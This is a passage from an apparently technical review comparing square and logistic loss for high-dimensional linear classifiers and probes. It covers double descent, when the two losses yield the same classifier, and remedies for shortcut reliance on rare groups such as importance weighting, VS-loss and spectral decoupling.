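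The table also shows that more data can increase error. If p stays fixed and the training set nearly doubles, from n = p/2 to n = p/1.1, the error rises from 12.4% to 29.7% with square loss but falls from 8.2% to 7.1% with logistic loss. More data can also increase error with logistic loss when some features are hidden. With logistic labels and γ = 2, Deng and colleagues found that a classifier using about 40% of the features had its lowest error with the smallest of three training sets and its highest error with the largest.

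### The two curves when model size varies

Kini and Thrampoulidis plotted both errors against κ while adding features, so signal strength rose with model size. Both curves showed double descent, and four similarities or differences between them matter for choosing a loss.

Below the logistic threshold, the two errors were almost the same. Kini and Thrampoulidis explain this with an earlier theorem that, for logistic labels and p smaller than n, square loss is approximately the best of the losses that have a finite minimum. But in the mixture with s = 2, the formulas give an error of 2.6% for square loss and 4.8% for logistic loss at the logistic threshold.

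In the plots, logistic loss had lower error than square loss whenever p exceeded n. Its error also changed little with the number of features around its own threshold, whereas the square-loss error rose and fell steeply around κ = 1. Someone who can't tune the model size carefully is therefore safer with logistic loss on data of this kind.

If model size can be tuned, either loss may be preferable. With logistic labels, the lowest point of the logistic curve was below that of the square-loss curve when γ = 2, but above it when γ = 5. The formula for s² suggests why. At κ = 0.5, the visible features carry 56% of the total s² when γ = 2 and 87% when γ = 5. There is therefore little reason to use a large model when γ = 5, and square loss is competitive with logistic loss for small models.

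The theory matched simulations at moderate sizes. Kini and Thrampoulidis used 500 training examples and averaged over 300 random datasets, and the errors fell close to the predicted curves, including at the peak. Deng and colleagues averaged over 500 datasets with 150 visible features. They ran gradient descent on logistic loss until it converged and solved for the maximum-margin classifier separately. The error rates agreed once the data were separable, even though the direction converges slowly in theory. But the simulated data came from the same Gaussian models as the formulas, so the match supports the mathematics without showing that it applies to real prompts.

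### Penalties and early stopping

The last column of the table is the lowest in every row, and this does not depend on the chosen numbers. Chen and El Alaoui give the probability of each possible mean direction given the training data, assuming that all directions were equally likely beforehand. For the mixture, this probability depends on the data only through the sum of the training vectors, so no method that starts without knowledge of the direction can do better than using the sum. All training after the first step makes the classifier worse here, and the choice of loss determines by how much.

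A strong penalty on large weights has a similar effect to stopping after one step. *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) analysed penalised versions of square, logistic and hinge loss (max(0, 1 − m)). The peak appeared when the penalty was weak, and in some cases a suitable penalty reduced the error to the best achievable level.

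The choice of loss can still matter when a penalty is used. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) compares the same three losses and reports that square loss does worst. A larger penalty removes square loss's error peak at n = p, but with many examples its error stays well above the best achievable level. Penalised logistic and hinge loss come very close to that level and show no double descent. Penalties also do not always help. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) lets the features have unequal variances and identifies conditions under which the unpenalised square-loss solution beats the penalised ones.

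*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is not expected to appear in networks trained with early stopping and random batches of data, both of which are standard for large networks. It also notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. The peak is a more realistic danger for a linear classifier on fixed features. If a probe reads 4,096 activations and its developer has about 4,000 labelled prompts, κ is close to 1. If the activations behaved at all like the Gaussian features in these models, square loss without a penalty would be a poor choice for that probe.

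### Trained classifiers against random perfect fits

The differences between the two curves would be surprising if a randomly chosen classifier that fits the training data perfectly usually generalised well, as in Madhow and Wang's theorem. Chen and El Alaoui examined whether this holds for linear classifiers on both the mixture and the logistic model.

They drew a weight direction uniformly at random from all those that classify every training example correctly. They proved that when the examples are few enough relative to the features, all but an exponentially small fraction of these directions have nearly the same error, so gradient descent can be compared with this typical error. In experiments with 3,000 features, s = 1 and between 30 and 3,000 examples, gradient descent on logistic loss had a lower error than this at every training-set size, but the advantage shrank as the number of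 examples grew.

Gradient descent on logistic loss therefore finds an exceptionally good solution in this setting because of its implicit bias. The result does not contradict Madhow and Wang's theorem, which assumes that a much smaller network explains the data. That assumption fails for the linear models here, because the true rule has as many parameters as the classifier.

Square loss can produce a classifier that generalises worse than one drawn at random from those that label every training example correctly. Chen and El Alaoui's equations give a typical classifier of this kind a positive correlation with the true direction, so its error is below 50%. The minimum-norm interpolator also labels every training example correctly, but its error approaches 50% as κ approaches 1 from above. An implicit bias towards short weight vectors does not guarantee a good solution when only one or a few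 exact fits are available.

### Features that differ in importance

In the models so far, all features have the same variance and are independent apart from the class means. Real features are correlated, and a few directions account for much of the variation. *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems* (d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues, 2021) derives the curves for inputs in which a tenth of the directions have ten times the variance of the others. The true labels come from a linear rule that depends mostly on the high-variance directions in the "aligned" data and mostly on the low-variance ones in the "misaligned" data.

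The classifier was a random-features model, a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. Unlike in the linear models, the number of parameters can vary independently of the number of input features. The error rates came from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and agreed closely with simulations on inputs of dimension 100.

Square loss reached zero training loss at p = n regardless of the data's structure. Logistic loss came close to zero at a smaller p on aligned data and a larger p on misaligned data, just as its threshold depends on signal strength in the simpler models. Test error had a clear peak under square loss. Under logistic loss, it had no peak without label noise and a much smaller one with it. In very large models, logistic loss had the lower test error on aligned data, and the gap widened as alignment increased. When alignment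 was very low, logistic loss did about as well as square loss or worse.

The same pattern appeared with real images. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained random-features models to tell odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST) and aeroplanes from cars (CIFAR-10). They kept the 100 directions with the most variation and rescaled them to make the prominent directions more or less dominant. The square-loss peak stayed in place and the logistic one largely disappeared, and logistic loss outperformed square loss by the most on the easiest version of each task. They note that this advantage seems at odds with experiments in which fully trained networks do equally well with square loss. One explanation they suggest is that training the first layer helps square loss exploit the structure of the inputs.

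Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework*, also relax the assumptions about the noise. They study mixtures with unequal variances and noise that need not be Gaussian, and their results apply to finite training sets, not only in the limit.

### From average error to shifted data

Every error rate above is an average over new inputs from the training distribution. The difference between 12.4% and 8.2% shows that the loss can change many verdicts, but not which classifier would do better on a new kind of attack.

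If the class means of the mixture shift, let s′ be the new mean's component along the old mean. Under both losses, the random part of the weight vector has no preferred direction, so with many features it is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, including the new mean. The error therefore becomes Q(s′/√(1 + ρ²)), where ρ for each loss is the same as before the shift.

Now suppose that intended features contribute 3 and a shortcut contributes 1 to s² = 4, and that the shortcut points to the wrong class after the shift. The new component is s′ = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. At κ = 2, the error rises from 12.4% to 28.2% with square loss and from 8.2% to 24.4% with logistic loss, so logistic loss still has the lower error. If the shortcut contributes 3 and the intended features 1, then s′ = −1. The error is then lower with square loss (71.8%) than with logistic loss (75.6%), but only because the square-loss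 classifier learned the training signal less well.

Because all features in this model have equal variance, the loss can't favour intended features over a shortcut. It only affects how closely the classifier follows the mixture of the two in the training data. These curves therefore can't show whether one loss resists shortcuts better than the other.

Unequal variances make average error a less reliable guide. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with square loss on inputs with an intended part and a correlated shortcut part. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replaced the intended part with that of an unrelated input and checked how much the output still varied with the original label. With more examples than features, the expected reliance was zero without a penalty and positive with one. They also proved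 that, when the intended features have equal variance and there are enough examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the shortcut.

A developer who picks the penalty by ordinary test performance will therefore accept some reliance on the shortcut. The same could happen to someone who picks a loss by the lowest point of its double-descent curve, although Bombari and Mondelli's proof covers only square loss. They also proved that a random-features model with far more parameters than examples behaves like a penalised linear model even when its own penalty is zero. This means such a model can rely on a shortcut that an unpenalised linear model with plenty of data would ignore.

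There is little theory on double descent under logistic loss. According to *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024), research on overparameterised models under distribution shift has concentrated on linear regression, mostly with the minimum-norm interpolator. Nobody seems to have derived double descent curves for both losses in the same setting, with shifted data and correlated features.

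## When the two losses produce the same classifier

With ten features per training example, the fully trained classifiers in the previous section had the same error rate under both losses. Two classifiers with equal error rates can still disagree on individual inputs, but with enough features the two losses usually produce the same classifier.

The two losses produce the same classifier when every training example is a support vector, which researchers call support vector proliferation. Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed it in plots of the maximum-margin and minimum-norm solutions for 32 evenly spaced training points, where the two curves lay exactly on top of each other.

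### The sign test

Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs and let y be the vector of labels. If the inputs are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator is β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, where β = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Since zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, the coefficient of zᵢ in this sum is yᵢβᵢ. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2022) proved in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* that every training example is a support vector if and only if every yᵢβᵢ is positive. The two solutions then have the same direction.

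The proof is short. Suppose every yᵢβᵢ is positive. The minimum-norm interpolator gives every example a margin of exactly 1 and is a sum of positive multiples of the training vectors, and these properties identify the maximum-margin solution. Now suppose that the two solutions have the same direction. The maximum-margin solution never contains a negative multiple of a training vector, and only one combination of linearly independent vectors gives a particular sum, so no yᵢβᵢ can be negative. (If one of them is exactly zero, the solutions still coincide, but with continuous random features this has probability zero.)

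Examples A and B both fail the test, because the multiples there were 7 and −2, and 1.5 and −0.5.

Hsu and colleagues also prove an equivalent version that is easier to interpret. yᵢβᵢ is positive exactly when the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to all the other examples gives example i a margin below 1. In Example A, the interpolator for (1, 0) alone is (1, 0), which gives the left-out vector (3, 1) a margin of 3, so the test fails. In general, the two losses agree only if every training example would get a margin below 1 from the interpolator fitted to the rest.

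### Agreement on a wrong answer

The two losses produce the same classifier in both examples if each training vector has its own extra coordinate of size c that is zero for every other input. In Example A, the vectors become (1, 0, c, 0) and (3, 1, 0, c). The extra coordinate could represent an odd phrase that occurs in only one prompt.

The private coordinates add c² to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and don't change the other entries. The values in the sign test are then proportional to 7 + c² and c² − 2 in Example A, and to 6 + c² and c² − 2 in Example B. In both examples, all the values are positive when c² exceeds 2. The table shows the common solution at c = 2. The test vectors have no private coordinates, because new prompts don't contain the odd phrases.

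| At c = 2, under either loss | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the sign test | 0.18 and 0.03 | 0.15 and 0.03 |
| Weights on the intended feature and the shortcut | 0.28 and 0.03 | 0.18 and 0.24 |
| Test vector | (1, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Margin on the test vector | 0.31, right | −0.53, wrong |

The classifiers trained with the two losses are both right in Example A and both wrong in Example B. A developer who trained a filter with each loss and found that the two filters always agreed could not tell from this whether they rely on a shortcut.

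At c = 2, the verdicts match those from logistic loss without private coordinates. Once the sign test passes, square loss can no longer subtract an example. Subtracting one had caused its mistake in Example A and prevented a mistake in Example B.

Much of the perfect fit at c = 2 is memorisation. The private coordinate supplies 72% of the first training vector's margin in Example A and 59% in Example B. Under square loss, private coordinates of size c affect the other weights exactly as a penalty λ|w|² with λ = c² would. The two classifiers therefore start to agree on the test vectors when c² reaches the penalty thresholds found earlier, 0.2 and 0.4, well before the solutions coincide at c² = 2.

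### How many features it takes

With many independent features, random inputs behave as if each had a large coordinate that no other input shares. Suppose there are p independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels are unrelated to them. Each training vector then has a squared length of about p, while the inner product of two different vectors typically has a magnitude of about √p.

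This gives a quick estimate of the number of features required. The interpolator fitted to all examples but one is roughly the sum of their training vectors divided by p. Its margin on the left-out example is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation √(n/p). The largest of n such margins is about √(2 log n) times that standard deviation, where log is the natural logarithm, so the largest margin stays below 1 if p is greater than 2n log n.

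Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu proved in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) that this threshold is correct for Gaussian features. As n grows, the probability that the two solutions coincide tends to 1 if p is a fixed percentage above 2n log n, and to 0 if it is a fixed percentage below. For 1,000 training examples, the threshold is about 13,800 features. The paper also reports simulations with six feature distributions, some of them discrete, using 400 random datasets for each combination of n and p. The transition appeared in the same place for all six, although the features were independent of one another in every case.

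At a fixed ratio κ = p/n, exact agreement becomes very unlikely as n grows, but the solutions can still be close. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula by Buhot and Gordon for the share of examples that are support vectors when a linear rule determines the labels of Gaussian inputs. It gives about 97% at κ = 5 and 99.8% at κ = 10. The data in the previous section came from a different model, but the high share of support vectors probably explains why the two error rates there were close at κ = 5 and equal at κ = 10.

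These results depend on measuring the weight vector by its Euclidean length. When Ardeshir and colleagues used the sum of the absolute weights instead, the two solutions coincided only with many more features. They conjecture that the number of features needed then grows faster than n log n. An optimiser that favours a small sum of absolute weights could therefore produce different classifiers under the two losses in cases where gradient descent produces the same one.

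### Why unequal variances raise the requirement

If features differ in variance, their number overstates how many dimensions the data really have. Hsu and colleagues use two measures of effective dimension. With feature variances λ₁, …, λₚ, they are

- d₂ = (λ₁ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²),
- d∞ = (λ₁ + … + λₚ) / (the largest λ).

Both d₂ and d∞ equal p when all the features have the same variance. With 10,000 features of variance 1, raising the variance of one feature to 1,000 reduces d₂ to about 120 and d∞ to about 11.

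Hsu and colleagues proved that the two solutions coincide with high probability when d₂ is much larger than n and d∞ is much larger than n log n. (Muthukumar and colleagues had needed d₂ to be much larger than n² log n.) Their theorem requires independent features without heavy tails, but holds for almost any relationship between an input and its label, including noisy labels.

A simple case shows why one dominant feature does so much damage. Suppose training vector i has the value uᵢ in a single shared feature, plus a private coordinate of size c. The sign test then requires, for every i,

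uᵢ(u₁ + … + uₙ) < c² + u₁² + … + uₙ².

If half the examples have u = 1 and half have u = 3, c² must therefore exceed n. A private coordinate that is large enough for two examples is far too small for 2,000, because every additional example raises the left-out margin on the examples with u = 3. With many features of equal variance, by contrast, the contributions of the other examples have random signs and mostly cancel. The shared feature causes this problem only because its strength varies. If u were the same for every example, the test would pass for any c above zero.

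Hsu and colleagues illustrate the effect with 32 training points and 32,769 trigonometric features. With one choice of variances, d₂ was 108, d∞ was 22, and all 32 points were support vectors. With another, d₂ was 3.2, d∞ was 2.2, and only 18 points were support vectors. The first case also shows that the two losses can produce the same classifier when d∞ is well below n log n, which is about 111 here, although these points were evenly spaced and not random.

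Adding features doesn't help if a few directions keep a fixed share of the variance. If one direction accounts for a tenth of the total, d∞ can't exceed 10, however many features there are. Nakayama (2026), in *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, studied this case with a fixed number of examples and a growing number of features. The inner products between examples stayed random and comparable in size to the squared lengths, so the error rate of the maximum-margin classifier did not tend to zero. Nakayama found that a high-variance direction harms the classifier even if it is perpendicular to the difference between the class means.

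### Losses other than logistic and square

Lai and Muthukumar studied a broad family of convex losses that includes logistic loss and a loss equal to 1/(1 + m) for positive margins m, which also keeps falling as the margin grows but flattens more slowly. They proved that, with high probability, gradient descent on any loss in the family converges to a direction that differs from the minimum-norm interpolator's by at most a constant times the larger of √(n/d₂) and n/d∞. All these losses therefore lead to nearly the same classifier when both effective dimensions are much larger than n. The extra factor of log n is necessary only for exact agreement.

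Exact agreement is much rarer for losses without exponential tails, which logistic loss has. For these other losses in the family, Lai and Muthukumar proved that agreement requires y to be an eigenvector of XXᵀ. This means that each training vector's inner products with all the training vectors, itself included, must add up to the same total. Random data almost never satisfy this condition.

Example A with c = 2 does not meet this condition, because the totals are 8 and 17. Gradient descent on the loss 1/(1 + m) ends up about 15 degrees away from the direction that logistic and square loss share, and the second training vector's margin is about 1.5 times the first's. The resulting classifier still classifies the test vector correctly, because the gradient steps also add only positive multiples of the training vectors.

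Lai and Muthukumar also cover classifiers with more than two classes, for which cross-entropy and square loss lead to the same solution if and only if a version of the sign test passes for every class. With k classes, the labels in that test are 1 − 1/k for the correct class and −1/k for each of the others.

### The loss used for testing

So far the training loss has varied. Muthukumar and colleagues also asked how the verdict on a minimum-norm interpolator depends on the loss used to test it. In their model, a single Gaussian feature determines the label, and the classifier's score on a new input has two parts. One is the true feature, scaled to variance 1 and multiplied by a factor S, which they call survival. The other comes from all the remaining features and has standard deviation C, which they call contamination. The two test errors are

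- squared error: (1 − S)² + C²,
- classification error: 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π.

A low squared error requires S to be close to 1 and C to be close to 0, whereas a low classification error only requires C to be small relative to S. For example, a classifier with S = 0.1 and C = 0.01 misclassifies only 3.2% of inputs, even though its squared error is 0.81, not much better than the 1 it would get by always predicting zero. A classifier with S = 0.9 and C = 0.4 has a much lower squared error, 0.17, but misclassifies 13.3% of inputs.

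Muthukumar and colleagues proved that this gap can become as wide as possible. One case of their model has n^1.5 features, of which √n have a higher variance than the rest. One of these determines the label, and together they account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. As n grows, both errors tend to zero if q is below 0.5. If q is between 0.5 and 0.75, the classification error still tends to zero, but the squared error tends to 1. Above 0.75, the classifier does no better than guessing. (For squared error the interpolator fits the true feature's values, and for classification error it fits their signs. In the limit, fitting signs multiplies survival by about 0.8, which doesn't affect the result.)

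In this model, d∞ is n^(q + 0.5) when q is at least 0.5, so Hsu and colleagues' conditions for the two losses to agree hold exactly when q is above 0.5. In the same range, the squared error becomes as bad as that of always predicting zero. The leave-one-out version of the sign test suggests why. If a classifier predicted label values well, the margins of left-out examples would be scattered around 1, and some would exceed 1, so the two losses would not agree exactly. Exact agreement is therefore most likely when scores on new inputs shrink towards zero.

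With S = 0.1 and C = 0.01, every training score is exactly 1 or −1, but scores on new inputs are typically about 0.1 in size. A filter with a threshold of 0.5, which looks sensible on the training data, would therefore block almost nothing on new inputs, even though the sign of the score is right 97% of the time. Choosing the threshold on held-out data avoids this problem.

Hsu and colleagues point out that support vector proliferation also makes an older way of predicting test error uninformative. Classical bounds limit the error of a maximum-margin classifier to roughly the fraction of examples that are support vectors, so the bound is 100% when every example is one. Yet for q between 0.5 and 0.75, the classification error tends to zero while every example is a support vector.

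Combining two sets of features can also affect the two test errors differently. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, constructed a case in which the minimum-norm interpolator classifies and predicts values well on either set alone, but only classifies well on the combined features. They also proved that two sets that each give good classification can give bad classification when combined. A developer who joins the activations of two layers into one probe therefore can't rely on testing each layer separately.

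### Whether real network features qualify

The exact result applies to a linear probe only if the developer trains it without a penalty until it converges and d∞ is much larger than n log n. With 1,000 training prompts, n log n is about 6,900, so every direction in the activations would have to account for much less than 1/6,900 of the total variance. Even if the features were independent and had equal variance, a probe that reads 4,096 activations would exceed the 2n log n threshold only with fewer than about 350 training prompts.

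Probes for language models often have fewer activations per example than that. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the number of activations as comparable to the number of labelled examples, and sometimes larger. They rescale every activation to the same variance so that a few activations don't dominate the penalty in their logistic probes. Rescaling also helps with effective dimension, but only partly, because strongly correlated activations can still concentrate the variance in a few directions.

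The available measurements of effective dimension also suggest that real features fall short of the regime where the two losses agree. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained language models of 70 to 250 million parameters with feed-forward layers of different widths. They measured the participation ratio of the activations inside those layers, which is the formula for d₂ applied to the variances along the principal directions. It grew roughly as the width to the power 0.4 to 0.6, though the fits were noisy. At that rate, doubling the width raises d₂ by only a third to a half. Since d∞ is never larger than d₂, widening the layers is an inefficient way to reach agreement between the losses. However, these models are small by current standards, and many probes read activations from outside the feed-forward layers.

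The measured dimension also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the mean from the activations. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that the mean direction dominates the variation in embeddings of language-model outputs unless the mean is subtracted. The theorems here assume features with mean zero, so the relevant effective dimension is the one measured after subtracting the mean.

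Effective dimension is only an indirect guide, because real activations are not independent random features. A developer can run the sign test directly on the activations of the training prompts, which requires solving one system of n linear equations.

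## Shortcuts and rare groups on shifted data

Relying on a shortcut causes training errors only if some training examples contradict the shortcut. For the role-play filter, these would be harmful prompts in plain wording and harmless prompts that use role-play. When such prompts are rare, a classifier can get most new ones wrong and still have a low average error. Researchers therefore often sort the data into groups by label and shortcut and report the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the groups. Errors on a group that is rare in training matter because the group may be common when the classifier is used.

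### Why larger models can do worse on rare groups

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) measured worst-group error on two image tasks while varying model size. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person has blonde hair, and few of the blonde people are men. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and most birds appear against a matching background. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally.

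Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the smallest network made some training errors and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks with no training errors had worst-group test errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the lowest among models with no training errors was 42.4%. The large models classified every rare training example correctly, but they used patterns that did not carry over to new examples. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising. In simulations with 3,000 examples, the increase in worst-group error disappeared when the groups were equally large or when noise replaced the shortcut.

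They explain this with a linear model that has a noisy intended feature, a nearly noise-free shortcut and many features of pure noise. With enough noise features, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier can then use them to memorise an example, raising its margin with almost no effect on the others, like the private coordinates in the previous section. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the examples that contradict it, while one that relies on the intended feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples, because that feature is noisy. Memorising more examples makes the weight vector longer, so if the contradicting examples are rare enough, the classifier that relies on the shortcut has the shorter weight vector.

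Sagawa and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier can then have a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The proof assumes that at most about one training example in 2,000 contradicts the shortcut, but one in ten was rare enough in the simulations. Without the noise features, the worst-group error of reweighted logistic regression stays below a quarter in a case with the same imbalance.

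### An example in which both losses fail

The theorem covers only the maximum-margin classifier, but a small example shows that square loss can fail in the same way. The example has 100 training vectors z. The first coordinate is the intended feature and is always 1. The second is a shortcut, equal to 10 in 90 of the vectors and −10 in the other 10. Each vector also has a private coordinate of size c.

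A weight of 1 on the intended feature and 0 on everything else gives every example a margin of 1, and the weight vector has a squared length of 1. Raising one example's margin by m through its private coordinate adds only m²/c² to the squared length, so memorising adds little when c is large. At c² = 200, the shortest vector with margins of 1 has a weight of 0.16 on the intended feature and 0.07 on the shortcut, and its squared length is only 0.16. It gives a new prompt a margin of 0.82 if the shortcut points to the right class and −0.50 if it points to the wrong one. The classifier starts to misclassify prompts whose shortcut points to the wrong class when c² exceeds about 46.

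Every training example passes the sign test here, whatever the size of c, so logistic and square loss produce the same classifier. Switching between them therefore does not help the rare group.

### Why extra weight on rare examples has no lasting effect

The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by how much more common such examples will be in use than in training. In the small example, this could mean weighting the ten rare examples nine times as heavily as the others, so that both groups count equally.

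Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for why this fails under logistic loss. Giving an example a weight of 9 is the same as including it nine times. Repeating an example only repeats its constraint, w·z ≥ 1, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same and gradient descent converges to the same direction. Wang and colleagues credit Xu, Ye and Ruan with the general proof, and Byrd and Lipton with first observing the effect in neural networks.

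The example weights don't change the square-loss solution either, but for a different reason. If some parameter vector gives every example a margin of 1, every term (1 − m)² is zero there and stays zero when multiplied by a weight of 9. Gradient descent from zero still ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, because the weights only rescale each example's contribution to a step. In the small example, the margin stays at −0.50 under either loss, whatever the weights.

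The weights do affect the classifier during training. On the first step from zero, a weight of 9 makes the shortcut contributions of the two groups cancel exactly, so the classifier does not use the shortcut and classifies every new prompt correctly. This effect is lost when training continues to the limit.

The two losses also respond differently to example weights at some model sizes. When a linear classifier has enough features to separate the classes but too few to match every label value, the weights still change the square-loss solution but not the limit of training with logistic loss.

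### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of importance weighting to the exponential tail of logistic loss. At a large margin m, an example with weight q has a loss of about q·exp(−m), so an extra margin of log q cancels the weight. For q = 9, the extra margin is 2.2, which becomes negligible as margins grow without limit.

They propose a loss that behaves like 1/m^α at large margins, for some positive α. Doubling all the margins then divides every example's loss by the same factor, so a heavily weighted example keeps its influence. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction that minimises

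q₁/m₁^α + … + qₙ/mₙ^α

among vectors of length 1 that classify every training example correctly. Unlike the maximum-margin direction, this one depends on the weights.

The best weights are much larger than the usual ones. Suppose that α = 1 and that the training vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Minimising the sum then gives each example a margin proportional to the cube root of its weight, and each training vector's coefficient in the weight vector is proportional to the same cube root. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the two classes contribute equally when each example of the smaller class has a weight of τ³ instead of the usual τ.

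Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for two noisy clusters with far more features than examples, tested on equal numbers from both classes. With weights between τ³/2 and 2τ³, the test error tends to zero if the data and the signal grow suitably. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. Under their assumptions, different training vectors are so nearly perpendicular that all of them pass the sign test, so training with square loss gives the same high error.

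Cubing the desired margin ratio also gives approximately the right weight in the small example. With α = 1, giving each of the ten rare examples a weight of about 740 makes their margins nine times as large as those of the others, and this weight is close to 9³ = 729. The resulting classifier labels new prompts correctly whether or not the shortcut points to the correct class.

Wang and colleagues then trained neural networks until they fitted all the training data, with ten random seeds per setting and no penalty on the weights. One task was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set and equal numbers in the test set. The other used 2% of the CelebA training data and a test set with groups of equal size. The table shows mean test accuracy with α = 1.

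| Weights | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, polynomial tail | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Usual | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Usual, raised to a power | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |

As the theory predicts, larger weights helped only the loss with the polynomial tail. Without weights, that loss did worse than cross-entropy, so the heavier tail is useful only to a developer who knows which examples to weight more.

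The largest reported gain is about 9.5 points on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy at the usual weights scored 57.8% and the new loss, with both α and the power tuned, scored 67.3%. Cross-entropy without weights scored 60.5%, so the gain over the better baseline is about 7 points.

### Losses adjusted by group

Another approach keeps the exponential tail but changes the margin that each group needs. The vector-scaling loss, or VS-loss, is

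ω·log(1 + exp(ι − Δm)),

where ω, ι and Δ can differ between groups. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyse this loss, which Kini and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

At large margins the loss is about ω·exp(ι)·exp(−Δm), so ω and ι together act as an ordinary importance weight and do not affect the limit. Δ changes the limit, because gradient descent leads to the shortest vector with Δm ≥ 1 for every example, which means a margin of at least 1/Δ. Setting Δ in proportion to group size therefore gives rare groups the largest margins.

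Behnia and colleagues prove that a well-tuned VS-loss can bring the worst-group error towards zero as the number of features grows, even with extreme imbalance and a shortcut signal as strong as the intended one. If Δ is 1 for every group, the error stays above a fixed level in the hardest cases, however the developer sets ω and ι. (For simplicity, the proofs use an exponential version of the loss.)

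They also show that, with enough features, every training example ends up with a margin of exactly 1/Δ. Gradient descent on the VS-loss then converges in the same direction as the minimum-norm interpolator that fits labels of ±1/Δ instead of ±1. A developer could therefore get the same classifier from square loss by giving rare examples larger label values.

In the small example, this gives the ten rare examples labels of ±9. Under square loss, the weights become 0.76 on the intended feature and −0.06 on the shortcut. New prompts get a margin of 0.16 if the shortcut is right and 1.35 if it is wrong, so the classifier classifies both correctly. The VS-loss with Δ = 1/9 for the rare group and 1 for the rest produces the same classifier. Here the target margins determine the result, whether the loss is logistic or square.

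The VS-loss can be hard to tune. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10 task, Wang and colleagues used it with settings in the published range and got a test accuracy of 58.6%. A wider search raised this to 69.3%, 2 points higher than they got with their own loss. The difference between the two searches is larger than most differences between losses in their experiments.

### Maximum margins and a perfect feature

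In Sagawa and colleagues' setting, the intended feature is noisy, so the shortcut helps a classifier fit the training data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that maximising the margin favours shortcuts even when the intended feature perfectly determines the label.

In their main example, Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with logistic loss on 1,000 examples, each with 300 features. The intended feature equals the label. The shortcut is ten times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 features are Gaussian noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier made no training errors, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It had fewer features than training examples, so overparameterisation can't be the explanation.

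The proof compares the lengths of weight vectors. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it is enough to classify the 90% of examples that agree with it. The noise features can classify the rest if their weights are a multiple of the sum of those examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. With d noise features, these weights raise the margins of the contradicting examples in proportion to d but change the other margins by only about √d. If the contradicting group is small and the shortcut large enough, the resulting vector is shorter than any that relies more on the intended feature than on the shortcut. The maximum-margin classifier must therefore also rely more on the shortcut than on the intended feature.

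Puli and colleagues propose making all margins equal instead. They prove that, in this model, when there are fewer features than examples, a classifier must use only the intended feature to have the same positive margin on every training example. A classifier that used the shortcut would have larger margins on examples where the shortcut matches the label.

Four modifications of logistic loss are meant to encourage equal margins. Each falls until the margin reaches a target and rises beyond it. One of them, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty λm², where m is the margin. With λ = 0.1, its minimum is at a margin of about 1.2. All four greatly improved on logistic loss in the linear example, and spectral decoupling reached a test accuracy of 100%.

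They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. CivilComments is the closest to a content filter, because its task is to detect toxic comments and its shortcut is the mention of particular demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two seeds.

| Loss and tuning method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
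| Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Cross-entropy, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

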